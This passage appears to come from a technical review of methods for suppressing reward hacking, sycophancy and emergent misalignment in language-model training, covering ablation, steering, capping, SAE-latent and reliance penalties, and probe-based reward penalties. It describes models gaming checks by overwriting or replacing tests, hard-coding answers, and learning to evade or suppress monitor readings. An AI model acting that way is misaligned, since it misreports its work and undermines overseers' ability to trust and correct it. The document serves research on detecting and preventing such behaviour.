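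Riché and colleagues tested CAFT as a baseline in nine supervised setups, each with training data that showed both a trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. In one setup, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. The wanted trait keeps a method from passing the test just by preventing learning. A learning rate of zero, for example, would prevent misalignment, but the model wouldn't learn any French.

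They made one change to how CAFT finds its directions. A model fine-tuned on the task data learns both traits, so some of the main differences between it and the starting model would reflect the wanted trait. They instead compared the starting model with a copy that had an adapter trained on other data to learn only the unwanted trait. They took the five largest components of the differences at each of three layers and ablated those that a judge model scored at least 70 out of 100 for relevance to the unwanted trait.

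On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best alternatives, which included adding the unwanted direction during training and asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt (inoculation prompting). In a setup where the unwanted trait was sycophancy and the base model had never learned to follow instructions, neither CAFT nor any other baseline suppressed sycophancy. Riché and colleagues' proposed method, which attaches a frozen adapter for the unwanted trait during training and discards it afterwards, partly suppressed it.

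The ranking is fairly weak evidence against ablation because the confidence intervals are wide and CAFT used a modified method for finding directions. In the four emergent misalignment setups, two of the baselines also had an advantage over CAFT, since each one's result was the best of three variants. The setups are still informative about sycophancy and misalignment as side effects of imitation, but they don't cover the case where the unwanted behaviour earns the reward.

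### Wu and Tang's projection during rollouts

Wu and Tang did test a form of ablation on reward hacking. While their models generated rollouts, they removed the shortcut direction from the activations in layers 60–75% of the way through the network, but only when the reading was positive:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\, h \cdot v)\,v.$$

The projection left activations that already pointed away from shortcuts unchanged. After training, it reduced the hack rate on test problems with the loophole open from 99.9% to 72.3% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 53.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, relative reductions of about 28% and 32%. When trained without the loophole and tested with it open, the same models hacked only 2.5% and 1.9% of the problems, so most of the hacking learned in training remained despite the projection.

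Wu and Tang attribute this to the projection working only at inference time, which lets the weights change in ways that get around the blocked direction. That can't be the full explanation as they put it, because they say the same of a penalty based on another model's judgement of each rollout. The penalty acts on the rewards used in training, and it reduced hacking much more than the projection did.

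Training may have reinforced hacking without bypassing the projection. Wu and Tang describe applying the projection during rollout generation, so the update could still have taught the unprojected model to hack along the shortcut direction. The hacks that still occurred under the projection would have supplied the examples, and GRPO gives large advantages to rare successes. It's also possible that the direction never controlled hacking much. The layers after the projected ones, a quarter of the network, could also have added the direction back.

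Testing the finished models with the projection on and off would help distinguish these explanations. If the models learned to hack using the shortcut direction, turning the projection on should sharply reduce hacking. If they learned to hack without using that direction, the projection should make little difference, although it should have reduced hacking in the starting model's early attempts. If the direction never mattered, the projection should not have reduced hacking in those attempts either.

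Wu and Tang report a single hack rate for each model and don't specify whether the projection was still on during evaluation. It was probably off, because they describe it as part of rollout generation. Among the models trained without the loophole, Phi-4-mini hacked 5.3% of problems after training with the projection and 2.5% after training without it, while Llama-3.2-3B hacked 1.0% and 1.9%. A working projection that was still on should have lowered both rates, so Phi-4-mini's higher rate also suggests it was off, but the rates are so small that the difference may be noise.

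Wu and Tang also didn't run a placebo in which they projected their control directions out during training. They used those directions only to test detection. Projecting out the wrong direction might also disrupt a quarter to a third of the hacks, since the vampire vector in the Qwen3-4B experiment showed that another method didn't need the right direction to have an effect.

No published study appears to have ablated a hacking direction in both the rollouts and the updates of reinforcement learning. The two versions of the method that do this, one keeping the ablation at deployment and the other lifting it, are the most coherent, and they seem best suited to reward hacking.

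### Adding the direction instead

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the opposite of ablation. The trainer adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and stops adding it at deployment. In the version that Riché and colleagues tested, $v$ is the average difference between answers to prompts that ask for the trait and answers to prompts that ask for its opposite. They added it at a single layer, at every token, with strengths of 1 and 5, and found that 5 worked better.

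A simplified example shows why adding a bad direction during training might prevent a bad habit. Suppose fitting the training data requires a total of 5 units of some trait, and the starting model contributes 1 along $v$. Ordinary training teaches the model to contribute the other 4, and it keeps them afterward. If the trainer adds 4 along $v$, the total is already 5, so the model's own contribution stays at 1 and is still 1 when the addition is removed. If the trainer adds 6 instead, training pushes the model's own contribution down to −1.

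Now suppose the trainer ablates $v$. Fitting the data still requires 5, and the model gets nothing from $v$, so training has to get all 5 from other directions. When the trainer removes the ablation, the original 1 returns and the total becomes 6. Ablation does worse than no intervention in this example because I assumed that other directions could supply the trait in full. If they could supply none of it, the model would go back to 1 here too.

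Unlike removing the direction, adding a constant leaves the gradient intact, so training can still change the earlier layers' reading along $v$, but the pressure to do so is weaker. Bhalla and colleagues similarly say that CAFT removes the model's representation of a concept, while steering changes how much of the reward is left for the concept to explain. They tested steering by planting traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5% of the prompts used to train Llama-3.1-8B. Steering during preference training substantially reduced how often the model showed these traits, though the size of the effect varied by trait.

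Preventative steering has helped when other groups used it as a baseline, but it has not performed best. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared it with their penalty on SAE latents in six domains of bad advice, at a range of strengths. For a similar level of performance on the intended task, their penalty prevented more emergent misalignment. The comparison puts steering at a disadvantage because the intended task was itself to give bad advice. Adding a direction for general misalignment may also supply some of the bad advice, in which case the model would not learn to give that advice itself.

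Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the more relevant test, which involved real reward hacking, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They gave Qwen3-8B an arithmetic puzzle and asked it to return a solution and the function that checks it. The model earned full reward if its solution passed its own check, so it could replace the check with one that always passes. Without intervention, it learned to do this in most rollouts.

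For preventative steering, they took the average difference in activations between hacking and non-hacking rollouts from the starting model, added it throughout training and removed it for testing. This reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. The model also solved fewer puzzles honestly than it did with their own method, which sends the updates from detected hacks to removable parts of the network. They ran each baseline with only three random seeds. Still, this is the closest published counterpart to ablating a hacking direction throughout reinforcement learning and then turning the ablation off.

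Preventative steering has a problem in reinforcement learning that it doesn't have with fixed training data. If the added direction makes every rollout in a group hack, they all earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. Training then doesn't reinforce the hack, but it doesn't teach the task either, because the group contains no honest solutions to reinforce. Riché and colleagues mention a related drawback of inoculation prompting, which can shift a model's exploration towards the unwanted strategy. Ablating the direction in the rollouts should instead make honest attempts more common, so it is worth trying despite its weaker record in supervised training.

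### Capping a finished model

The cap that Meek and colleagues place on a finished model avoids the problem of what training will do. It acts only when the reading exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\, h \cdot v - \tau)\,v.$$

With the earlier $h = (3, 1)$ and a threshold of 2, the cap subtracts $0.6v$ to give $(2.64, 0.52)$, which has a reading of 2. The cap leaves an activation with a reading of 1.5 unchanged. Wu and Tang's projection is the same operation with a threshold of zero, so it alters every activation with a positive reading.

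At layer 35 of Qwen3.5-27B, Meek and colleagues chose thresholds that separate hacking passages from the rest of the model's reasoning. A lower threshold has a stronger effect but interferes with more of the model's ordinary reasoning. They also froze the model and trained the direction, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Using 108 passages in which the model commits to a hack, they adjusted the direction until the capped model was less likely to write those passages and more likely to write short refusals to cheat. They kept the cap on during this training, so they trained the direction under the same conditions in which they would use it.

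Capping reduced hacking without a comparable loss of capability, and directions from coding tasks also reduced hacking in tasks written in ordinary language. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had less success steering a finished model. Steering gave a worse trade-off than their training penalty, but they were trying to undo emergent misalignment and didn't use a cap.

A cap on a frozen model has an advantage over every form of ablation during training, because the weights can't adapt to it. Meek and colleagues keep their detector out of training for that reason. The advantage is lost if someone trains the model further with the cap in place. The cap wouldn't affect hacks that keep the reading below the threshold, and training would reinforce those hacks if they still earned the reward.

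## Penalising the direction in the training loss

A trainer can add a penalty to the loss instead of editing the activations. Training then finds weights that keep the penalty small. The penalty can measure how strongly a concept is present or how much the output depends on it, and the two choices lead to quite different models.

### Expression and reliance

Suppose a model screens résumés, and its activation for each applicant has two numbers, one for relevant experience and one for gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman). It scores applicants with

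$$s = 2 \times \text{experience} + 0.5 \times \text{gender},$$

so a man scores one point more than a woman with the same experience. An expression penalty grows with the size of the second number, which pushes the model to stop recording gender. A reliance penalty grows with the 0.5, which pushes the model to leave gender out of the score but lets it keep recording it.

Fel and colleagues argue that trainers need both kinds of rule, because a model often has to represent something that should never appear in its output. To refuse a harmful request, for example, a model must recognise the harm and base its refusal on it, without writing anything harmful. Checking the two kinds of rule also requires different evidence. Another model can read an answer and judge whether it contains harmful content, but it can't tell from one résumé and its score whether gender affected the score, because that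 depends on the computation inside the screener.

Sycophancy fits a reliance rule best, because an assistant has to register a user's mistaken belief to correct it. The assistant is sycophantic when it lets that belief change its answer.

For reward hacking, the natural rule restricts what the model expresses in its output, since the trainer wants it not to overwrite the tests or open the forbidden file. Penalising the concept inside the model is riskier. A model that notices a loophole and leaves it alone also represents the hack, and it relies on that representation when it decides to hold back. Penalising either the representation or the reliance on it could therefore weaken the restraint along with the hacking. Fel and colleagues chose a reliance penalty for sycophancy and an expression penalty, subtracted from the reward, for reward hacking.

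The suitable rule for deception depends on the case. An expression rule suits false statements, because they are outputs and the model still needs an internal concept of deception to spot a scam. But if a model behaves well only when it believes someone is watching, a reliance rule would fit better, because the problem is the behaviour's dependence on that belief.

### BLOCK-EM's one-sided penalty

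Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method, BLOCK-EM, penalises expression in the activations. It uses 20 SAE latents at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had selected because the latents could induce and repair misalignment. They split these into a set $K^+$, whose activity rose when fine-tuning on bad financial advice made the model misaligned, and a set $K^-$, whose activity fell. They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it with the penalty, which takes four steps to compute.

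1. Run the model in training and a frozen copy of the original on the same example.
2. Read the 20 latents in both models at every token of the answer.
3. For each latent in $K^+$, subtract the frozen model's value from the current one, and square the result if it is positive. For each latent in $K^-$, do the subtraction the other way round. A negative result counts as zero.
4. Add up the squares, average them over the tokens, multiply by a strength $\lambda$ and add the result to the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

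As a formula, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max\big(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max\big(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\Big],$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of latent $k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the frozen copy.

Suppose a latent in $K^+$ has the value 0.5 in the frozen model. If training raises it to 0.8, the latent adds 0.09 to the sum, but if training lowers it to 0.3, the latent adds nothing. A latent in $K^-$ that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 0.04. The strengths in these experiments are large, but they multiply the squares of small numbers. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, a latent that exceeds its reference by 0.03 at every token adds 0.9 to the loss.

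The frozen copy is useful because a well-behaved model may also activate these latents, for instance when it discusses fraud. Comparing the two models on the same text lets each latent stay as active as it originally was. The direction of the penalty on each latent also matters, since the penalty suppressed misalignment much less when Ustaomeroglu and Qu randomly reassigned latents between $K^+$ and $K^-$. Penalising only one of the two sets was also less effective than penalising both.

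### One epoch of training on bad advice

The researchers fine-tuned the model in a single pass through 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They then tested it on 29 prompts about other matters, such as deception and power-seeking. They had not used any of these prompts to select the latents. Two judge models rated the answers.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers were misaligned. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made more answers incoherent. With the later layers frozen, the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% and avoided most of the increase in incoherent answers.

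Penalising the same 20 latents at a strength of 13,000 reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains of bad data, including health advice, legal advice and code with security flaws. Latents found with bad health advice also worked for financial advice.

The results are less encouraging for methods that remove a single direction. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply only at about 13. The three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect when penalised alone, so the drop came from penalising enough latents together. The penalty was much less effective at the last layer, though the SAE for that layer came from a slightly different version of the model.

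### Comparison with general restraints

A simpler defence is to keep the whole model close to its starting point. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe a loss of the form

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from those of the original. It needs no SAE and no misaligned copy. However, it resists every change in the predictions, including the ones the task requires.

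Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested KL regularisation at eight strengths from 0.01 to 1. For similar reductions in misalignment, it weakened the intended behaviour more than BLOCK-EM did. Inoculation prompting also gave a worse trade-off than BLOCK-EM.

The comparison disadvantages KL regularisation, as it did preventative steering, because KL regularisation pulls the model's predictions on bad advice back towards those of the original model, which directly opposes the intended task. The gap might be smaller for a harmless task with an unwanted side effect.

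Using 20 random latents failed, and using reassigned ones gave weaker results, which is good evidence that BLOCK-EM works through the latents it selects.

These results all concern emergent misalignment, not reward hacking. A model can fit the training data well by giving bad financial advice, without giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Misalignment still gradually returned when training continued for more epochs. Reinforcement learning would probably push against the penalty much more strongly, because there the hack itself earns the reward.

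### Measuring reliance

To penalise reliance, Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, split the network at one layer. The part before it produces an activation $h$, and the part after it turns $h$ into a single number $s(h)$, such as the score for a class of images. The gradient $\nabla s(h)$ lists how fast the score changes with each entry of $h$, and its dot product with $v$ gives the sensitivity of the score to a small move along the concept's direction. The simplest reliance penalty squares this sensitivity:

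$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(h) \cdot v)^2\big].$$

In the résumé example, $\nabla s = (2, 0.5)$ and the gender direction is $v = (0, 1)$, so the sensitivity is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. Squaring prevents positive and negative sensitivities from cancelling out across examples. Because the sensitivity is a derivative, training has to compute how it changes with the weights, which usually takes a second backward pass through the network.

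This version has a weakness if the earlier layers are also learning. The model could record gender as 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, and multiply it by 0.05 instead of 0.5. Every applicant would get the same score, but the squared sensitivity would fall from 0.25 to 0.0025. A penalty on the size of the reading has the opposite weakness, since the model could record a tiny number and multiply it by a large one.

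Another version, called Gradient × Input, multiplies the sensitivity by the reading along the direction,

$$\nu = (\nabla s(h) \cdot v)\,(h \cdot v),$$

and penalises $\nu^2$. This estimates how much the concept contributed to the score. In the example, the contribution of gender has size 0.5 before and after the rescaling, so the trick doesn't lower the penalty.

Fel and colleagues also tried other versions. One, called Shuffle, replaces an example's reading with another example's and measures the change in the score. Another adds random noise along the direction. They prove that all the versions lead to the same solutions when the score is a linear function of fixed activations and some of the best solutions to the task ignore the concept. The versions can behave differently in a deep network whose earlier layers are also learning.

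The researchers first tested the penalties on photographs of birds, using the image model DINOv2. In the 2,066 training images, land birds always appeared against land and water birds against water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They estimated the background direction from a separate set of 64 birds, each shown against both backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% on the hardest combination of bird and background. With a reliance penalty at the last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version of the penalty.

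Like a reward hack, the background was a shortcut that always worked in training. But the bird itself predicted the label just as well, so the model could stop using the shortcut without losing training accuracy. Wu and Tang's models had no equally good alternative, because they were solving few LeetCode problems honestly when they started hacking.

### What a stop-gradient changes

Gradient × Input is a product of two factors, and training can shrink either one. Let $w$ be the weight that the résumé screener gives to gender and $g$ the gender reading. The penalty is $(wg)^2$, with derivatives

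$$\frac{\partial (wg)^2}{\partial w} = 2wg^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial (wg)^2}{\partial g} = 2w^2g.$$

For a male applicant, with $w = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, these are 1 and 0.5. The first pushes the scoring layers to use gender less, and the second pushes the earlier layers to represent it less. A penalty intended to limit reliance on gender can therefore limit its expression in the earlier layers.

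A stop-gradient makes the training program treat a quantity as a constant when computing the update. Applying one to $g$ sets the second derivative to zero, so the penalty can only push the model towards ignoring gender.

Fel and colleagues tested this on the bird images by varying the share of the gradient passing through the reading. At small shares, the original background probe kept working. Past a critical share, training abruptly switched to removing the background from the direction the probe reads, and a stronger penalty lowered that threshold. A trainer who wants to keep using a direction for monitoring therefore has good reason to use a stop-gradient with this penalty.

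### Sycophancy from data that looks neutral

Fel and colleagues' main test of reliance penalties in language models builds on a puzzling result about sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different replies, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

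Yang and colleagues had found that preference training added little sycophancy to three model families, including OLMo 3. They used different benchmarks, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Preference training may make a model much more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure without making it much more sycophantic in other ways.

Blank and colleagues found almost nothing in the preference data that would teach a model to give in to users. Users made a factual correction in only 11 conversations, and the model did not wrongly agree in any of them. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

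They traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the small Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Because DPO trains a model on the differences between the two answers, it can make that model more like the large Qwen and less like the small one, even in situations the data doesn't cover.

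Swapping the labels was a strong test of this explanation. A model trained only on those pairs gave in 35% of the time, but 0.6% of the time when the small model's answers became the preferred ones. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of answer-writers, the log ratio of the writers' own sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. Imitating the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase caused by DPO, so the contrast with the rejected answers evidently matters.

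Filtering works poorly because the effect comes from small differences across the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues scored every pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matched the change in activations that DPO caused. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring of about 260,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. They estimate that a developer could discard more than 70% of the data and still get the full effect. An easier remedy is to choose preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select them from a large pool of models.

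### Penalising reliance during DPO

Fel and colleagues kept the data unchanged and tried to change what the model learned from it. They wanted the model to gain the abilities it would normally gain from DPO without becoming more sycophantic.

They compared several directions for sycophancy by steering with them. The most effective came from pairs of replies to the same challenge, one apologising and changing the answer, the other politely standing firm. Steering along it varied the share of changed answers from 0% to 90%, while a random direction lowered the share only to 43%. They computed the most effective direction from the pre-DPO model, so they didn't need a copy that had already become more sycophantic.

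For the reliance penalty, the score $s$ was the model's preference margin between the two answers in a pair. The model could still learn to favour the preferred answer, but the penalty discouraged it from relying on the sycophancy direction to do so. In the run they document in most detail, they trained on 124,942 pairs and applied a Gradient × Input penalty at layer 17 of 32, with $\lambda = 0.3$. They recomputed the direction every 10 steps and averaged it with the previous estimate, so that the penalty would still target sycophancy if its direction changed during training. The penalty also worked with a fixed direction.

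With Gradient × Input, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, while the model fitted the preference data about as well as it did under ordinary DPO and kept nearly all the benchmark gains. Preventative steering with the same direction was the next best method. Three others did no better than simply lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by reducing everything else the model learns:

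- Filtering removed up to 30,000 pairs that scored high on a sycophancy probe. The best probe reduced sycophancy slightly, but the words that activated it most looked much like those that activated a random direction.
- Reward shaping penalised individual answers. As Bhalla and colleagues define it, the method replaces an answer's reward $r$ with $r - \lambda s_u$, where $s_u$ is the answer's score for the unwanted concept.
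- Inoculation prompting asked for sycophancy in the training prompts.

Blank and colleagues' data on agreement helps explain why penalising individual answers failed. In DPO, such a penalty changes the margin only by the difference between the two answers' scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge model rated agreement in the preferred answers 0.01 lower on average than in the rejected ones. A penalty using those ratings would have slightly favoured the answers from the more sycophantic model.

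A trainer can penalise reliance on the sycophancy direction without finding the answers responsible for it. The penalty measures how much the model's preferences have come to depend on the direction, which can build up over thousands of pairs even if each contributes very little. Fel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: the failed methods need some sign of sycophancy in the data, whereas Gradient × Input and preventative steering change the direction of the updates.

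But the Shuffle and noise versions of the reliance penalty also failed, even though they should agree with Gradient × Input in the linear case. Shuffle may have failed because sycophancy readings hardly differ between ordinary answers. If one answer has a reading of 5.0 and another 5.1, swapping them barely changes the margin, so the penalty is tiny, while Gradient × Input multiplies the sensitivity by the full 5. A larger $\lambda$ could make up for the difference in size, so the small penalty is at most part of the explanation, and it doesn't explain why the noise version failed. The success in this experiment was limited to one version of the reliance penalty.

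Gradient × Input also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, and a small search between 0.1 and 1 was enough to find a suitable $\lambda$. The result for the 32B model is less certain because ordinary DPO raised its sycophancy less, so there was a smaller increase to prevent. In the tests of all three models, a user disputes a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty also prevents flattery or agreement with a user's opinions.

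Fel and colleagues also looked for the layers responsible for the improvement by copying layers from a 7B model trained with the penalty into one trained with ordinary DPO. Copying five consecutive layers that ended at or just after the penalised layer reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. Copying a single layer reproduced up to 20% if it came before the penalised layer and none if it came after. This is a little surprising for a reliance penalty, because a model could stop using a concept by changing only the later layers that use it. The penalty seems to have worked mainly by changing what the earlier layers passed on, even though a new probe could still detect sycophancy in the activations.

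## Using the direction to lower the reward of suspect answers

In reinforcement learning, a trainer can use the direction to lower the reward for a suspected hack, which ablation and loss penalties leave unchanged. The model generates rollouts with its activations unmodified, and the trainer measures each rollout's activations along the direction. Before the update, the trainer lowers the reward of rollouts with high measurements, so training reinforces them less or discourages them.

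Ablation works only if the model uses the direction to produce the hack. A reward penalty depends much less on this than on how accurately the direction detects hacks, so the direction's reading must rise when the model hacks and keep doing so as the model changes.

### Probes inside a reward model

The idea started with sycophancy. In training from human preferences, a separate network called a reward model reads each answer and scores it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on the reward model's own activations and subtracted its output from the score:

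$$\hat R(t) = R(t) - \lambda S(t).$$

Here $t$ is a prompt with its answer, $R$ is the original reward and $S$ is the sycophancy score, computed from the average activation over the answer's tokens. $S$ can be negative, so an answer that the probe scores as unsycophantic gains reward.

They trained the probe on about 400 examples. When trained only on opinion questions, it learned to flag any agreement, so they added questions where the user is right and agreeing is not sycophantic. They chose $\lambda$ so that, among answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

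In a test of the corrected reward, OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on a poem that the user claimed to like or dislike, and the comment with the highest reward was kept. As the number of comments grew, the winning comment followed the user's opinion more closely under the original reward but less closely under the corrected one. However, this procedure selects among answers without changing OpenChat's weights, so OpenChat had no chance to learn a kind of flattery that the probe misses.

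Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, did train models on a corrected reward. They compared a model's answers before and after preference training, and fitted a new reward network that explains the difference. They then used an SAE to split that network's score into contributions from separate latents, and marked the latents that contributed unusually much on known examples of hacking. With $\hat R_{\text{hack}}$ for the marked contributions and $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$ for the rest, the corrected reward is

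$$\hat R_{\text{clean}} - \eta\,\hat R_{\text{hack}}.$$

One model had learned to refuse 23.4% of harmless requests. Further training on $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$ alone lowered the rate to 10.8%, and subtracting the marked part as well lowered it to 8.2%, so penalising the hack worked somewhat better than just not rewarding it. The method repairs a model that has already learned the hack, and it needs 100 to 500 examples of that hack.

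### Advantage Modification

A trainer can also take the reading from the model that is learning. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, the current version of their paper on LeetCode hacking, call their method Advantage Modification. They take each rollout's reading $s_i$ along the shortcut direction and compare it with the rest of the group:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\, 0.1)},$$

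where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The floor of 0.1 keeps tiny differences from producing large values of $z$. They then change the reward in one of two ways:

$$\text{additive:}\quad r_i' = r_i - \alpha \max(z_i, 0)$$

$$\text{multiplicative:}\quad r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z)$ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, as in a probe. The term $\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]$ is 1 if the rollout's reading is above average and 0 otherwise. GRPO computes the advantages from the changed rewards.

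Take a group of four, with one hack, one correct solution and two answers that compile but fail the tests. Only the hack has a high reading. With $\alpha = 2$, the value Wu and Tang used, the two forms give these results:

| Rollout | $z$ | Original reward (advantage) | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 1.73 | 3.5 (+1.00) | 0.04 (−0.79) | −2.45 (−1.41) |
| Correct | −0.58 | 3.5 (+1.00) | 3.5 (+1.72) | 3.5 (+1.42) |
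| Failed | −0.58 | 0.5 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.46) | 0.5 (−0.01) |
| Failed | −0.58 | 0.5 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.46) | 0.5 (−0.01) |

Without a penalty, GRPO reinforces the hack and the correct solution equally. With either penalty, GRPO discourages the hack, and it reinforces the correct solution more strongly because the group's average reward is lower.

At $\alpha = 2$, the multiplicative form, which Wu and Tang describe as a discount, reverses the reward of every rollout with an above-average reading, including a correct solution that happens to read slightly above average. This is because $\sigma(z)$ is more than 0.5 for any positive $z$, so $1 - 2\sigma(z)$ is negative. The reward also drops abruptly at the average. A rollout with a reward of 3.5 keeps all of it at $z = 0$ but gets about zero just above that.

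At $\alpha = 1$, the multiplicative form only discounts the reward, leaving between 0 and 50% of it. In the paper's tests on Phi-4-mini, the hack rate was 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$, with little change at higher values. The method seems to work well only with the reversal.

The additive penalty also weakens as hacks become more common. Suppose that in a group of 16, all hacks share one high reading and all other rollouts share a lower one. With four hacks, each has $z = 1.73$, and the additive penalty cuts its reward to 0.04. With eight hacks, $z$ falls to 1 and each hack's reward is 1.5, three times that of an honest failure. The multiplicative form still gives each of the eight hacks a reward of −1.62. This difference could explain the multiplicative form's advantage, but so could Wu and Tang's explanation that it reduces high rewards the most, while the additive form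 subtracts the same amount whatever the reward.

Neither form can stop hacking in a group that consists entirely of hacks. The hacks with above-average readings lose reward, the others keep 3.5, and training reinforces the hacks with the lowest readings. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average readings to avoid rewarding the model for suppressing its reading, but in such a group the model still has an incentive to suppress it. The penalty therefore has to work while groups still contain answers that aren't hacks.

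### Where the score comes from

Wu and Tang describe taking the activation at the last token of the prompt, but the method couldn't work that way. A language model computes each activation from only the current token and earlier ones, so the activation at the end of the prompt is the same for every rollout in the group. Every $z_i$ would be zero, the penalty wouldn't change the rewards, and the models would have hacked as much as they did without it.

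The reading presumably came from somewhere in the answer, since the paper elsewhere projects each rollout's activations onto the direction. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose the position. By the last token, the model has already written the whole hack, whereas a reading near the start could detect only a plan to hack.

### How much hacking it prevented

The hack rates below were measured on test problems after training, with the loophole open during both training and testing. The third column of rates is for a penalty based on an external language model's judgement of each rollout.

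| Model | No penalty | Additive | Judge | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 47.9% | not tested | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 44.0% | not tested | 16.0% |

The multiplicative form reduced hacking far more than projecting the same direction out of the activations during rollouts, which removed less than a third of it. We would expect this if the incentive is the main problem. The 24.9% for Phi-4-mini may make the method look slightly better than it is, because Wu and Tang used that model's results to choose $\alpha$, but the other three models showed similar reductions with the same $\alpha$.

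The direction's lead over the judge is 6.7 points in one model and 8.5 in the other. This is weak evidence that activations reveal hacking better than a judge does, because a penalty's effect depends on its size as well as on how well it picks out hacks. Using a direction takes less compute, though, because the model computes the activations anyway.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A trainer who can flag suspect rollouts could drop them from the update instead of lowering their reward. Wong and colleagues compared the two options in a December 2025 benchmark with Qwen3-4B and the same LeetCode loophole. Without intervention, the model hacked in every run and ended up hacking 79% of test problems.

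Their probe was a logistic regression on the original model's activations. The examples of hacking were answers from models that had already learned to hack, and they covered three loopholes and several names for the test function so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting `run_tests`. The probe reached an AUC of 99 before training, and they set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers. They either subtracted 3 points from a flagged rollout's reward, as much as a correct solution earns, or removed the rollout from its group before GRPO computed the advantages (screening).

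With the penalty, none of the three runs learned to hack. The final hack rate was 0%, and no run produced more than three hacks in about 51,000 rollouts. With screening, one of the three runs learned to hack.

The probe worked better than a monitor with 90% accuracy, even though it classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training. Wong and colleagues made the monitor by flipping a random tenth of the true labels. When they based the penalty on this monitor, the model learned to hack in one run in three, and the average hack rate was 15%. They suggest that the probe may respond to precursors of hacking. The probe's mistakes may also have been mostly false alarms, which encourage hacking less than missed hacks do.

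Hacks that the monitor misses keep their full reward, so if it misses one in ten, the average hack still earns 0.8. An average honest attempt earns more, but GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem. When a problem is too hard for the model, every honest attempt fails and earns at most 0.5, so GRPO still reinforces hacking. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average hack's reward to −0.1, but it would also further reduce the reward of honest answers flagged by mistake.

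Screening is also weak because it discards hacks without penalizing them. In the run where screening failed, the probe became less accurate and flagged more than half of the rollouts. The few hacks it missed made up a large part of the remaining rollouts, and they got most of the reinforcement because few honest answers succeeded. Screening with perfect labels did much better, but hacking still rose slowly to 0.9%. Those labels covered only successful hacks, and failed attempts kept becoming more common.

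### Penalising failed attempts

A failed hack earns the same 0.5 reward as an honest failure, so ordinary GRPO doesn't favour either. Penalising attempts could train the model to stop trying to hack before it succeeds. Wu and Tang's models took about 25 steps to start hacking successfully, so a trainer would have had some time to act.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested whether a monitor trained on successful hacks also detects failed ones. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming contest problems. In each attempt, the model had up to three rounds of writing code and seeing the test results. Some prompts let the model edit the tests. They labelled each attempt for whether the model took a shortcut, such as weakening a test or hard-coding an answer, and, separately, for whether the shortcut fooled the visible tests.

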